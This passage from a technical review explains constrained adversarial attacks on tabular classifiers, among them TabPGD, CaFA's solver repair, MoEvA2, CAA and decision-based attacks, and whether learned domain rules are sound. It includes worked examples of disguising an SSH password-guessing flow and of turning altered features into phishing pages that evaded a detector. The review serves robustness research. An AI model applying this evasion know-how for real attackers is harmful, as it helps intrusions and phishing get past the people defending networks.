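- **Categorical features** have no small steps. TabPGD adds up the gradients of each one-hot column over all the steps so far and switches to the category with the largest sum.

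For example, suppose that the columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP have gradients of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 in the first step. TabPGD chooses UDP, which has the largest value. If the next gradients are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1, the running sums are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, so it switches to TCP. Using the sums makes one unusual gradient less likely to change the category. The record has exactly one protocol after each step.

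TabPGD then clips each feature to its permitted range and to the perturbation budget, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the example. The budget applies only to ordered features, so a categorical feature can change to any other category.

The team set the step size $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $\varepsilon$, which is 0.08 characters for the address length. Rounding to the nearest whole number would cancel such a small step every time, unless the program kept track of the fractions. The published pseudocode accumulates gradients for categorical features but not for whole-number features.

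Some models, such as TabNet (a neural network designed for tables), represent each category as a point in a continuous space instead of a one-hot code. For these models, the attack moves the point along the gradient and then picks the category whose point is nearest.

TabPGD may still change many features, so Ben-Tov and colleagues added an extension, CWL0, based on an image attack by Carlini and Wagner. CWL0 runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run it gives every feature the score

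$$p_i = \frac{g_i \cdot \delta_i}{R_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\delta_i$ is the change that TabPGD made. The product estimates how much the change contributed to the attack. For a categorical feature, CWL0 adds up the scores of its one-hot columns. It then freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again on the rest, for up to 30 rounds or until the attack stops improving.

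Suppose a run changed three features. The address length has a gradient of 0.6, a change of 5 and a range of 240, so its score is 0.6 × 5 / 240 = 0.0125. The digit count scores 0.03 and the share of external links scores 0.006. CWL0 freezes the share of external links, which has the lowest score, so the attack can no longer break any rule about links.

CWL0 cut the number of changed features by up to half. CaFA's successful attacks changed 15 to 30 per cent of the features on average, or roughly two to four in tables of 10 to 13 columns. Even with the solver switched off, CaFA's altered records broke fewer of the mined rules than those of most other attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues presume this is because CaFA changed so few features.

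### Refinement with a diffusion model

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, repair the record several times during the attack with a diffusion model. Such a model learns from genuine records to which a program has added random noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise, and removing the estimated noise in stages turns a distorted record into a realistic one. Their method, CARDIFF, adds a correction for explicit rules to each stage:

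$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \gamma_t d_t, \qquad d_t = -\frac{\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})}{\lVert\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})\rVert_2}$$

Here $x'_{t-1}$ is the record after the network has removed some noise. $\Phi$ is a function that is zero when the record satisfies the rules and positive otherwise, so $d_t$ is the direction that reduces the violation fastest. The attack alternates between a few PGD steps, which raise the loss, and a round of refinement.

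Suppose a rule requires total bytes to equal bytes in plus bytes out, and a record has a total of 103, with 50 in and 50 out. If $\Phi$ is the square of total minus in minus out, its value is 9. The direction $d_t$ lowers the total and raises the other two by equal amounts, so a correction of the right length gives 102, 51 and 51, which satisfies the rule. This approach suits sums, but it changes all three columns, which uses up any budget that limits the number of changed features.

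The length of the correction is

$$\gamma_t = \frac{\langle r_t, d_t\rangle + \lambda\,\Phi\,\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert}{1+\lambda\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert^2}$$

The vector $r_t$ points from the current record to the network's estimate of the clean record, $\langle r_t, d_t\rangle$ is its component along $d_t$, and $\lambda$ weights the violation. Dogoulis and colleagues report good results with $\lambda$ close to zero. The formula then reduces to $\gamma_t = \langle r_t, d_t\rangle$, so the rules determine only the direction of the correction, and the network's estimate determines its size. If $r_t$ points against $d_t$, $\gamma_t$ is negative and the correction makes the violation worse.

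The method can also fail if the record starts too far from real data. Dogoulis and colleagues tested it on a standard surface from chemistry with three low points, and from a distant start the refinement sometimes settled in a shallower one instead of the deepest. In an attack, a larger perturbation budget makes such a start more likely.

### Which attacks came with learned rules

Four of the seven methods came with rules learned from data, at least in part:

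| Method | Where the rules enter | Rules in the original publication |
|---|---|---|
| C-PGD | Penalties in each step, plus repair | Hand-written |
| CAPGD | Penalties in each step, plus repair | Hand-written |
| CAP | Multipliers in each step | Learned for two datasets, hand-written for two, both for one |
| Adaptive JSMA | Choice of feature in each step | Learned, with a hand-picked primary feature |
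| CSP | Solver after the attack | Learned clauses |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | Solver after the attack | Mined denial constraints |
| Diffusion refinement | Correction between rounds of PGD | Predefined formulas |

Learned rules could replace the hand-written ones in the other three. Equations from the null space are the easiest to substitute because they already give a smooth measure of violation. Mined logical rules need the translation with minimums, and their number is also a problem. If 360 penalties were enough to make C-PGD fail, the 5,000 limits that CaFA keeps are likely to cause more conflicts, though many of the resulting penalties will be zero for any given record.

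### Why enforcing every rule at every step can trap an attack

CSP and TabPGD apply the learned rules only after the attack has finished. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues instead enforced all the learned clauses after each step. In some cases the attack could then reach only small regions around the original record, which they compare to "archipelagos".

The earlier example of protocols and services shows how such islands arise. SSH runs only over TCP, NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS can use either. Suppose an attack starts from SSH over TCP, changes one feature per step, and would fool the model with NTP over UDP. It can't change the protocol first, because SSH over UDP is forbidden, or switch to NTP first, because NTP over TCP is forbidden. The only permitted route goes through DNS and takes three steps. A gradient-based attack will take it only if the switch to DNS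 raises the loss. An attack that enforces the rules only at the end can pass through SSH over UDP and reach a valid record in two steps.

Gaps in the data, such as a lack of medium-sized packets, have the same effect on numeric features. If the gap covers a fifth of the scale, an attack with steps of 0.01 needs about 20 steps to cross it. But the first step into the gap breaks a learned rule, the repair moves the value back to the edge, and the attack repeats this until it runs out of steps. If medium-sized packets are rare but possible, the attack gets stuck only because of the dataset, and the model looks more robust than it is.

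The records that satisfy an equation such as "total equals in plus out" form a single connected plane, and an attack can reach any point on it by recomputing the total after each step. This makes repair during the attack, as in C-PGD and CAPGD, much safer for equations than for exclusions. The Adaptive JSMA also checks its rules at every step, yet Sheatsley and colleagues reported misclassification rates above 95 per cent. Its rules specify only which columns each protocol allows, so they probably leave larger regions to search than the later clauses do.

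Sheatsley and colleagues give no figures for the experiments with strict enforcement, so it isn't clear how often attacks became trapped. Penalties and multipliers reduce this risk because they let a record cross a forbidden region when the increase in loss outweighs the penalty. But the attack may stop inside that region, and then only a repair can make the record satisfy the rules.

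## How do solvers and search algorithms find attacks that obey the rules?

When an attack ends with a record that breaks the rules, a solver can try to repair it. The solver holds most of the record's features fixed and looks for values of the remaining few that satisfy all the rules. Search algorithms instead generate many candidate records and keep the ones that come closest to both fooling the model and obeying the rules.

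### A repair by hand

Recall the rule set that Valiant's algorithm learned for protocols and services:

$$(x_1 \in \{0\} \vee x_2 \in \{B, C\}) \wedge (x_1 \in \{1\} \vee x_2 \in \{A, B\})$$

The protocol is 0 for TCP or 1 for UDP, and the service is A for SSH, B for DNS or C for NTP. Suppose somebody is guessing passwords over SSH, and the classifier detects the flow, (0, A). An adversarial attack switches the protocol to UDP, and the classifier then classifies the flow as harmless. But SSH doesn't run over UDP, so the new record, (1, A), breaks the first clause.

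The rule set accepts four records, and each of them is a possible repair. The scores in this table are invented, and the classifier reports an intrusion when the score is above 0.5:

| Record | Changed from (1, A) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, A), UDP and SSH | – | 0.3 | misclassified, but impossible |
| (0, A), TCP and SSH | protocol | 0.9 | detected |
| (1, B), UDP and DNS | service | 0.2 | misclassified |
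| (1, C), UDP and NTP | service | 0.6 | detected |
| (0, B), TCP and DNS | both | 0.4 | misclassified |

If the solver frees only the protocol, the only solution is (0, A), which is the original record, so the repair undoes the attack. If it frees only the service, DNS and NTP both satisfy the rules. Only DNS preserves the misclassification, but the solver doesn't use the scores, so it may return either.

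The rules exclude impossible flows, but a possible flow can still be useless to an attacker. For example, a flow that carries DNS can't guess SSH passwords. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore keep each feature within the range observed for the record's true class during both the attack and the repair. If no password-guessing flow in the data used DNS, this limit would exclude both repairs that fool the classifier.

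### DPLL: freeing a fifth of the features

To make repairs automatically, Sheatsley and colleagues adapted DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland), a classic algorithm for finding values that satisfy a logical formula. It accepts rules in conjunctive normal form, which is how Valiant's algorithm returns them. The repair runs as follows:

1. For each feature, count how many clauses its current value satisfies.
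2. Free the features with the lowest counts, up to 20 per cent of all features, and fix the rest.
3. Guess a value for one free feature.
4. If a clause can now hold only through one remaining free feature, restrict that feature to the values that satisfy the clause.
5. If a clause can no longer hold, return to the last guess and try another value. Stop when every feature has a value and every clause holds, or when no guesses are left.

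If both features in the example are free and the algorithm guesses TCP, only the service can satisfy the second clause. Step 4 therefore leaves SSH and DNS as the possible services, and the algorithm never tries NTP.

Each feature's count in step 1 is the largest number of clauses that changing the feature could break. If one feature's value satisfies 600 clauses and another's satisfies 50, changing the first can break up to 600 clauses and changing the second at most 50. The real numbers are usually lower, because other features may satisfy the same clauses. Freeing the features with low counts therefore leaves most of the rule set intact. In the record (1, A), each value satisfies only the second clause, so the counts tie and can't be used to choose which feature to free.

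Two teams use this heuristic but give opposite explanations for it. Sheatsley and colleagues describe the features with the lowest counts as the most constrained, and so the most likely to make the rule set reject the record. Ben-Tov and colleagues free the same features but describe them as the least constrained, and so the easiest to change safely. The second explanation fits the clauses better, for the reason just given. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that other heuristics may work better, such as one based on how much a feature's count varies between records.

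The 20 per cent limit on freed features is a compromise. Freeing more features gives the solver more possible repairs, but lengthens the search and makes the solver more likely to overwrite a change that fooled the model. The team reduced the phishing table to ten features, so the solver can free two.

For continuous features, DPLL chooses a bin rather than an exact value. The repair then moves the value to the nearest edge of that bin. If the attack set a feature to 0.62 and DPLL picks the bin from 0.25 to 0.50, the repaired value is 0.50.

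The solver failed on about 40 per cent of the phishing records that PGD had altered, but on almost none of those altered by CSP, the team's attack that changes one feature per step. If the solver can free every feature that an attack changed, a repair always exists, because the original values are one solution. The solver may be able to do this when an attack changes two features, but PGD can change all ten, which leaves at least eight altered values fixed. Sheatsley and colleagues give a similar explanation, that PGD spreads its changes over many features while the repair budget allows only a few.

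### Z3: looking for the smallest repair

CaFA replaces DPLL with Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as true-or-false statements, so it can use the mined denial constraints directly, without bins. CaFA gives Z3 one formula that contains the selected limits, the structure constraints and a bound on how far the repair may move each ordered feature, which was 1/30 of the feature's range in the experiments.

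CaFA also frees as few features as it can. It ranks the features by the same counts as before and uses binary search to find how many to free, up to 50 per cent. With ten features, the number is between zero and five, and CaFA could try two first. If Z3 finds a solution, one or none may be enough. Otherwise, the search continues with three to five. Three calls to Z3 are enough in this example. Binary search works because freeing another feature never removes a solution, since the solver can leave the extra feature at its current value.

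CaFA's repair is the smallest for that ranking, but another choice of features may need fewer changes. For example, CaFA allows both of the top two features to change even if the first has nothing to do with the broken rule and changing the second alone would fix it.

For example, suppose an attack produces an address with 62 characters and 64 digits, and the rule requires fewer digits than characters. If the digit counts in the data have a range of 120, the repair can change this count by up to 4. If only the digit count can change, the possible repairs are 60 and 61 digits. If the model is easier to fool with more digits, 61 is the better choice, but the formula does not include this preference. As future work, Ben-Tov and colleagues list a repair that accounts for misclassification and cost. They also suggest requiring the record to satisfy most of the rules instead of all.

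Repair can push the total change past the attack's budget. TabPGD, the attack that CaFA runs first, can change each feature by up to 1/30 of its range, or 0.033. After repair, the largest change in each successful phishing record averaged 0.05 for one type of model. This suggests that the solver's allowance is added to the attack's.

### Compliance is guaranteed, success is not

When a solver returns a repaired record, the record satisfies every rule in the formula. If Z3 reports that no solution exists, that is proven only for the features that CaFA freed and the distance it allowed. The solver does not guarantee that a repaired record will still be misclassified, because the classifier isn't part of the formula.

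Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both effects with TabPGD and its extension CWL0, which reduces the number of changed features. The models were standard neural networks:

| Dataset | Compliant before repair | Compliant after | Misclassified before repair | Misclassified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50% | 93% | 94% | 64% |
| Bank marketing | 16% | 66% | 78% | 45% |
| Income | 21% | 62% | 88% | 65% |

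Repair made many records compliant, but lowered the attack's misclassification rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. About a third of the bank records still broke a rule afterwards, because Z3 found no solution when it could change only half the features, and only by small amounts. When the team replaced the denial constraints with clauses from Valiant's algorithm, the solver repaired every record in all three datasets, even those from plain PGD.

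Simonetto and colleagues report a more extreme case. They ran PGD on 389 botnet flows, then used Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, to repair each result by finding the nearest compliant record within the perturbation budget. The model misclassified all 389 records before the repair, but none of them complied. After the repair, all of them complied and the model classified every one correctly. On 4,000 loan applications, Gurobi found a compliant record for only 2.4 per cent, and none of these fooled the model. A repair can therefore undo the attack even when the solver looks for the nearest compliant record.

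### MoEvA2: evolving a population

After this failure, Simonetto and colleagues made the rules part of the attack. One result was C-PGD, which subtracts penalties for broken rules from the loss. The other was MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, produces new ones by combining and changing them, and selects the best for the next generation. It needs no gradients. For each candidate $x'$ of an original record $x$, it tries to minimize three numbers:

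$$g_1 = h(x'), \qquad g_2 = \lVert x' - x \rVert_p, \qquad g_3 = \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x')$$

Here $h(x')$ is the probability the model assigns to the malicious class, $g_2$ is the size of the change, and $g_3$ is the sum of the penalties that C-PGD uses. A candidate is a successful attack if $g_1$ is below the model's decision threshold, $g_2$ is within the budget, and $g_3$ is zero.

The population starts as identical copies of the original record. The team found that this works better than starting from random records, because the original already satisfies the rules. Each generation then has four steps.

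In **crossover**, the algorithm picks pairs of parents, cuts the list of features at two points and swaps the part in between. For example, the features might be protocol, service, packets and bytes, with parents (TCP, SSH, 12, 900) and (UDP, DNS, 2, 150). Taking the middle two features from the second parent gives the child (TCP, DNS, 2, 900), which is allowed. Taking only the protocol from the second parent gives (UDP, SSH, 12, 900), which breaks the rules.

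Simonetto and colleagues chose this operator because children keep their parents' feature values, which helps preserve compliance but doesn't guarantee it, as the second child shows. Dependencies are more likely to survive between columns that are next to each other in the table, because a cut is less likely to separate them. Crossover has no effect in the first generation because all the parents are identical.

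**Mutation** randomly changes some features of each child. It leaves immutable features alone and keeps every other feature within its range, so it cannot break those structure constraints, but it can break relation constraints.

**Evaluation.** The model scores the candidates, and a program computes their distances and penalties.

**Survival.** One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the candidates that no other dominates, then repeats the comparison among the rest until the next generation is full. If the last group is too large, it prefers candidates that differ from one another. Consider these four, with a decision threshold of 0.25 and a budget of 0.2:

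| Candidate | Malicious score $g_1$ | Change $g_2$ | Violation $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| R | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3 |

P dominates R because R has a higher score and a larger change. None of P, Q and S dominates another, so if the population has room for three, R drops out. Q is already a successful attack. S breaks a rule but survives because it has the lowest score and the smallest change. Its descendants may obey the rules again, so MoEvA2 can cross forbidden regions that block an attack that enforces every rule at each step.

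Equality rules are the hardest for this kind of search. If a rule requires one continuous column to equal the sum of two others, random changes to all three will almost never satisfy it. The search can leave these columns at their original values, but then it misses any attack that requires changing them. To change them, it needs either a tolerance in the equality check or a repair function that recomputes the total.

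MoEvA2 treats all three objectives as equally important, so it can also sacrifice compliance to get more misclassifications. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added their 5,000 mined limits to its objectives for the bank data, the share of compliant records fell from 66 to 48 per cent, while the share of misclassified records rose from 21 to 27 per cent. The income data showed a smaller shift in the same direction. An evaluator can discard the non-compliant results, but there may be no compliant ones left.

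### What the search needs, and what it costs

MoEvA2 needs the model's probability for a class, the rule set, and a list of the features it may change. If the model returned only a label, $g_1$ would stay at 1 until a candidate happened to fool the model, so the search couldn't favor candidates that came closer to fooling it. MoEvA2 doesn't need the model's parameters, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient.

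Evolutionary search needs many queries. With 100 children per generation, 100 generations require about 10,000 model evaluations per record, whereas a 100-step run of PGD needs 100 gradient computations. Some records need fewer generations, however. Against the neural network for loans, MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84 per cent after 12 generations.

Ben-Tov and colleagues timed the attacks on 500 test records from each of their three datasets, one record at a time. CaFA took roughly as long as plain PGD and was much faster than MoEvA2, the attack closest to it in success. The solver took up a notable part of CaFA's time. CWL0 reduced that part because the solver has less to repair when the attack has changed fewer features.

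### CAA: gradients first, search for the rest

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines the two kinds of attack. It first attacks every record with CAPGD, the successor to C-PGD that adapts its step size. It keeps each result that is misclassified and obeys the rules, then runs MoEvA2 only on the remaining records.

Suppose CAPGD takes 0.1 seconds per record and MoEvA2 takes 10. For 1,000 records, MoEvA2 alone needs 10,000 seconds. If CAPGD succeeds on 800 of them, CAA needs 100 seconds for CAPGD and 2,000 for MoEvA2 to search the other 200, so it is almost five times faster than MoEvA2 alone. If CAPGD succeeds on none, CAA takes 10,100 seconds, 1 per cent longer than MoEvA2 alone. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, who developed CAA, report that it was up to five times faster than MoEvA2.

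Combining the two attacks helps because they fail for different reasons, and CAA fails on a record only if both do. C-PGD failed on the botnet data, where the gradients of 360 rules interfered with one another. MoEvA2 adds up the same penalties without computing their gradients, and it succeeded on all 389 flows. However, CAA's first stage needs gradients, so an attacker who can only query the model has to use the search alone.

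### Attacks that see only labels

Decision-based attacks are designed for services that return a class but no probability. Boundary Attack starts from a record that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that would make the model classify it correctly. HopSkipJump also works near the boundary between classes, but uses the model's labels for nearby points to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

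Silva and colleagues adapted both attacks to tables in AURORA, an open-source tool for testing robustness. Their corrections to whole numbers and one-hot codes, described earlier, don't enforce any relation constraints. Because the corrections come after the attack has finished, they can undo its success, as a solver's repair can. The team tried to make 737 malicious flows look harmless to CatBoost, a model built from decision trees. Both attacks succeeded on every flow before correction, but rounding one feature and restoring the one-hot codes of two others cut the success rate to 12 per cent for Boundary Attack and 48 per cent for HopSkipJump.

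AURORA also includes A2PM, an attack built for tabular data, which comes closer to enforcing a dependency. Silva and colleagues configured it with the protocol, the connection state and their combinations, so it can treat protocol and state as a pair. The two numerical features only had limits on how far each could change, and no rule linked them to each other or to the protocol.

The run times for altering 1,000 flows without a particular target class differed enormously:

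| Attack | Time for 1,000 flows |
|---|---|
| A2PM | 0.17 s |
| ZOO | 2.24 s |
| HopSkipJump | 196 s |
| Boundary Attack | 422 s |

These are the versions with corrections, which took less than four seconds longer than the originals. ZOO, which estimates a gradient from small changes in the model's scores, never fooled CatBoost. A likely reason is that a decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so most small changes to the features have no effect and the estimated gradient is zero.

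Silva and colleagues want future versions to enforce validity at each step. For relation constraints, a decision-based attack could reject every non-compliant candidate, as if the model had classified it correctly. This would guarantee compliance without changing the rest of the algorithm. But almost every random step would break a rule such as "total equals in plus out", so the attack would need to recompute the total before querying the model.

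### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Compliance with the rule set | Speed | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or CSP, then DPLL | Guaranteed if the solver finds a repair | No timing published | Gradients |
| CaFA (TabPGD, then Z3) | Guaranteed if the solver finds a repair | About as fast as PGD | Gradients |
| MoEvA2 | Encouraged by an objective, then checked | Much slower than CaFA | Class probabilities |
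| CAA | Encouraged in both stages, then checked | Up to five times faster than MoEvA2 | Gradients and probabilities |
| Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in AURORA | Not enforced, only whole numbers and one-hot codes | 0.4 s and 0.2 s per record | Labels |
| A2PM in AURORA | Combinations of categories only | Under 0.001 s per record | Query access |

The AURORA times come from a dataset with four features and cannot be compared with those for CaFA or MoEvA2, which other teams measured on other models and data. The requirements in the last column often determine which attack can be used, regardless of speed. Tree-based models such as random forests and CatBoost provide no gradients, so CaFA and CAA cannot attack them unless the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate the target. MoEvA2 can attack such models directly, as long as they return probabilities.

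## Do the learned rules match the real ones?

A solver that repairs a record guarantees only that the record satisfies the learned rule set $T$. If $T$ lacks a real dependency, the repaired record may still be impossible. If $T$ contains a false rule, the solver may change or discard a record that a real attacker could produce.

### Soundness and completeness

Let $X$ be the set of all records that could really occur. A rule set is *complete* if it accepts every record in $X$, and *sound* if it accepts nothing else:

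$$\text{complete: } x \in X \Rightarrow x \models T \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } x \models T \Rightarrow x \in X$$

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A set with no rules is complete because it accepts everything, and a set that rejects everything is sound. In practice, rule sets are partly sound and partly complete. When an evaluator uses the rules to judge attacks, an unsound set makes the attacked model look weaker than it is, while an incomplete set makes it look stronger.

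Nobody can list all the records in $X$, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate both properties from test records that were not used in mining. They estimate completeness as the share of these records that comply with $T$. The records are all genuine, so any that $T$ rejects are errors.

Soundness is harder to estimate because the data contain no impossible records. The team therefore creates some by breaking *golden rules*, which are dependencies that people have written down and treat as true:

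1. Take a test record that complies with $T$.
2. Pick a golden rule and give a feature a random value that breaks it.
3. Check whether $T$ rejects the altered record.

The team does this for every compliant record and every golden rule. The estimated soundness is the share of altered records that $T$ rejects. Because the original records comply, any rejection must come from the alteration.

The bank marketing data have four golden rules:

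| Golden rule | Records that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| If the bank did not contact a client in its previous campaign, the outcome of that campaign is "unknown" | 100% |
| The outcome is "unknown" if, and only if, the bank did not contact the client | 100% |
| A student is single and at most 35 years old | 99.8% |
| An administrator has secondary education | 100% |

For example, the test can break the first rule by giving a client the outcome "success" for a campaign in which the bank never contacted them.

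### 100 rules do as well as 51,000

The team measured several rule sets on 1,500 test records. For denial constraints, the table counts the practical limits that remain after fixing the second record of each pair:

| Rule set | Limits or clauses | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses from Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 100 denial constraints, one training record each | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
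| 5,000 denial constraints, one training record each | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 training records each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The set of 5,000 limits accepted about 1,325 of the 1,500 genuine records. Breaking four golden rules, one at a time, in each accepted record gives about 5,300 altered records, and the set rejected nearly 4,000 of them. Valiant's clauses accepted almost every genuine record but rejected only about 470 of roughly 5,950 altered ones.

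The clauses perform so poorly because the team, like Sheatsley's, learned them with $k = 1$, which produces clauses that changing one feature rarely breaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues also attribute the poor performance to this setting, which favours completeness. The experiment doesn't show how good the rules could be with a larger $k$.

The denial constraints show the trade-off between soundness and completeness. Adding a rule can only make a set reject more records, which improves soundness when those records are impossible but reduces completeness when they are genuine. With 3.5 million limits, the set rejects every altered record but also about 86 per cent of the genuine ones. It would probably reject most harmless alterations too, but the test doesn't include any.

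The F1 score combines the two properties in one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{completeness} \cdot \text{soundness}}{\text{completeness} + \text{soundness}}$$

The F1 score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either value is low. The largest set is useless for judging genuine records, and its F1 score is only 25 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57 per cent.

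For its attacks, the team chose the set of 5,000 limits, which had the highest F1 score. That score is probably a little high, because it is the best of several measured on the same records and golden rules. Even this set rejects about one genuine bank record in nine. With the same settings, completeness was 84.7 per cent on the income data and 95.4 per cent on the phishing data.

### What the soundness score leaves out

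The score covers only rules that somebody wrote down. The 11 features of the bank data form 55 pairs, and the golden rules link the features in only four of them. If $T$ misses a dependency between the features in any other pair, the score doesn't change. People may also most easily think of rules that are obvious in the data, which a miner would find easily too.

The four rules also overlap. The second includes the first, so contradictions in a client's contact history make up half of the test. If the 5,000 limits reject all of these contradictions, an overall score of 75.1 per cent means that they reject only about half of the records that break the other two rules. The overall score isn't enough to tell whether this happens.

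Two of the golden rules aren't real limits. A student can be married or over 35, and 0.2 per cent of the clients break the student rule. An administrator can have a university degree, although the team found no such administrator in the data. When $T$ rejects a 40-year-old student, this counts as a success in the test, even though such a client can exist.

Random values can also make the violations too easy to detect. Suppose a web address has 60 characters, and the test breaks the rule about digits by drawing a digit count between 60 and 120. The average draw is 90, which even a rough limit may reject. An attack with a small budget might stop at 60 or 61 digits, which the same limit may accept. Soundness against real attacks could therefore be lower than the published figures.

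The golden rules are also not independent of the people who built CaFA. Two of its four authors, Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost, had identified the bank rules in earlier work, and the team wrote the five phishing rules. In the phishing results, the F1 score also rose as the set grew, roughly peaking at 5,000 limits.

### Separating real dependencies from coincidences

CaFA ranks its rules by statistics, which cannot distinguish a real dependency from a coincidence that fits the data equally well. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) adds a check on what the rules mean. Its system, NetNomos, mines logical rules from network data, and then a human, or a language model that draws on networking texts, discards the meaningless ones.

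In one example, the miner finds that whenever a link is congested during a 50-millisecond window, incoming traffic reaches at least half of the link's capacity for at least one millisecond of that window. The filter keeps this rule but discards another, that outgoing traffic always exceeds all retransmitted traffic in both directions.

Discarding a rule never reduces completeness, and it reduces soundness only if the rule excluded impossible records. A filter that removed only coincidental rules would therefore improve completeness without reducing soundness. The language model selects only from rules the miner found, so it cannot add one that contradicts the data, but it can still keep a coincidental rule or discard a real dependency.

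Filtering cannot add missing rules. Hè and colleagues found that older database methods, including the miner by Chu's team, are not expressive enough to formalize network knowledge. The congestion rule, for instance, requires something to happen at least once within a series of measurements, while a denial constraint only compares values in two records. Miners also cannot learn rules about quantities nobody measured. But data can reveal dependencies that arise when several parts of a network interact. Textbooks and protocol documents seldom cover these because they describe each part separately. Golden rules taken from such documents would miss them too.

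### Rules about networks and rules about attackers

Sheatsley and colleagues had already tested in 2021 whether their clauses accept new records. They learned the clauses from the training records alone and counted the test records that violated at least one:

| Dataset | Violating test records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 401 | 1.7% |
| Phishing | 14 | 0.45% |

Completeness was therefore about 98 per cent for the network data and more than 99 per cent for the phishing data, close to what Ben-Tov's team later measured for the same kind of clause on the bank data. Sheatsley's team concluded that the rules generalize well, and contrasted the low violation rates on genuine records with those for adversarial examples, of which up to 82 per cent broke a rule. A low violation rate on genuine records is not evidence of soundness, because an empty rule set would have a rate of zero. The higher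 rates for adversarial examples do show that the clauses reject some inputs, but the 82 per cent figure comes from PGD, an attack whose examples are easy to catch because it changes most features at once.

The team also looked for particular rules. For each dependency that it expected, it constructed records to check whether the clauses had captured it. It reports two successes:

- If a TCP connection ends in a rejection during the opening handshake, the number of bytes sent is zero.
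- If an opening packet has the same address and port as both source and destination, it never gets a reply.

The first rule holds partly because NSL-KDD counts bytes only after the handshake. If the software counted them from the first packet, the same traffic could break the rule. Like golden rules, these checks cover only what somebody thought to look for. Sheatsley and colleagues were still exploring a systematic comparison of the learned rules with the internet protocol specifications.

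The clauses also included a rule that when connections to a particular service fail during the handshake, they are spread across many destinations. Nearly all the flows with this pattern were probe attacks, in which an attacker contacts one machine after another to see which services respond. The rule describes how these attackers behaved, not what a network allows. An attacker could make repeated failed connections to a single machine, but the rule set would reject the resulting record. This is an error of completeness, and the test records may not expose it if their attackers behaved the same way.

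### When the domain changes

Learned rules describe the domain as it was when the data were collected. If the domain later changes (*concept drift*), rules that were accurate can become too strict or too permissive.

In the earlier example, SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both. If NTP later starts running over TCP as well, the old rules reject genuine flows, so completeness falls. If DNS instead stops running over TCP, the old rules accept flows that can no longer occur, so soundness falls.

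Sheatsley and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of new records that break a rule and treating a rise above some threshold as a sign of drift. This detects the first change, because each NTP flow over TCP breaks a rule, but not the second, because the remaining traffic still satisfies all the old rules. An operator would have to learn from another source that the network no longer supports DNS over TCP, and then restore the clause that forbids it.

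A rise in violations can also have other causes, such as an attack that ignores the dependencies. Even when nothing has changed, an operator would expect about 17 violations in every 1,000 flows, based on the 1.7 per cent rate measured on NSL-KDD. The team used the test set as a stand-in for new traffic, so its figures don't show how quickly rules go out of date in a working network.

### Eleven phishing pages

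Soundness and completeness apply only to feature vectors, but an attacker needs a working web page or program. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore tested whether they could turn altered feature vectors back into real web pages. They took 11 recent pages from PhishTank that their own detector had caught, altered the pages' feature vectors with several attacks, and tried by hand to make each page match its new vector.

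CaFA's attacks led to pages that looked the same as before and evaded the detector in up to six of the 11 cases (about 55 per cent). Plain PGD and PGD combined with Valiant's clauses both did worse. But adding the mined denial constraints to CaFA did not improve on the version that only respects structure constraints and changes as few features as possible.

The mined rules missed the subtler dependencies between link shares, so a repair could turn one impossible record into another. For example, one golden rule for phishing allows a certain coded feature to equal 1 only if external links and links that are empty or lead back to the page together make up less than 30 per cent of all links. If this feature equals 1, the two shares are 15 and 10 per cent, and the solver raises the second to 20 per cent to satisfy a mined limit, the total becomes 35 per cent and breaks the golden rule. An attack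 that leaves the links unchanged cannot introduce this error, even if nobody has learned the rule.

Eleven pages are enough to show that some altered records correspond to real, working pages, but too few to estimate how many do. If the pages were a random sample, six successes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample is also too small to rank similar attacks. For one version to beat another at the 5 per cent level on the same pages, it would have to succeed on at least six pages where the other fails, and never fail where the other succeeds. Denial constraints brought no visible benefit here, but a test this small doesn't prove that they are useless.

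The team itself also judged which records it could build, and a more skilled or patient attacker might have built more. Drift may also have affected the results, since the rules came from a dataset published in 2019 and the team collected the pages around 2024. Such a study is often impossible for intrusion detection because many datasets lack the original packets from which the features were computed.

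### What a real attack needs besides compliance

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out general conditions for attacks on real objects. The problem space contains the objects themselves, and a function $\varphi$ computes the features of each one. For software and web pages, this function usually has no inverse, so a feature vector doesn't tell the attacker which object to build. A successful attack must meet four conditions:

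- **Available transformations.** The attacker can actually make the changes. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any without breaking it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object still does its job.
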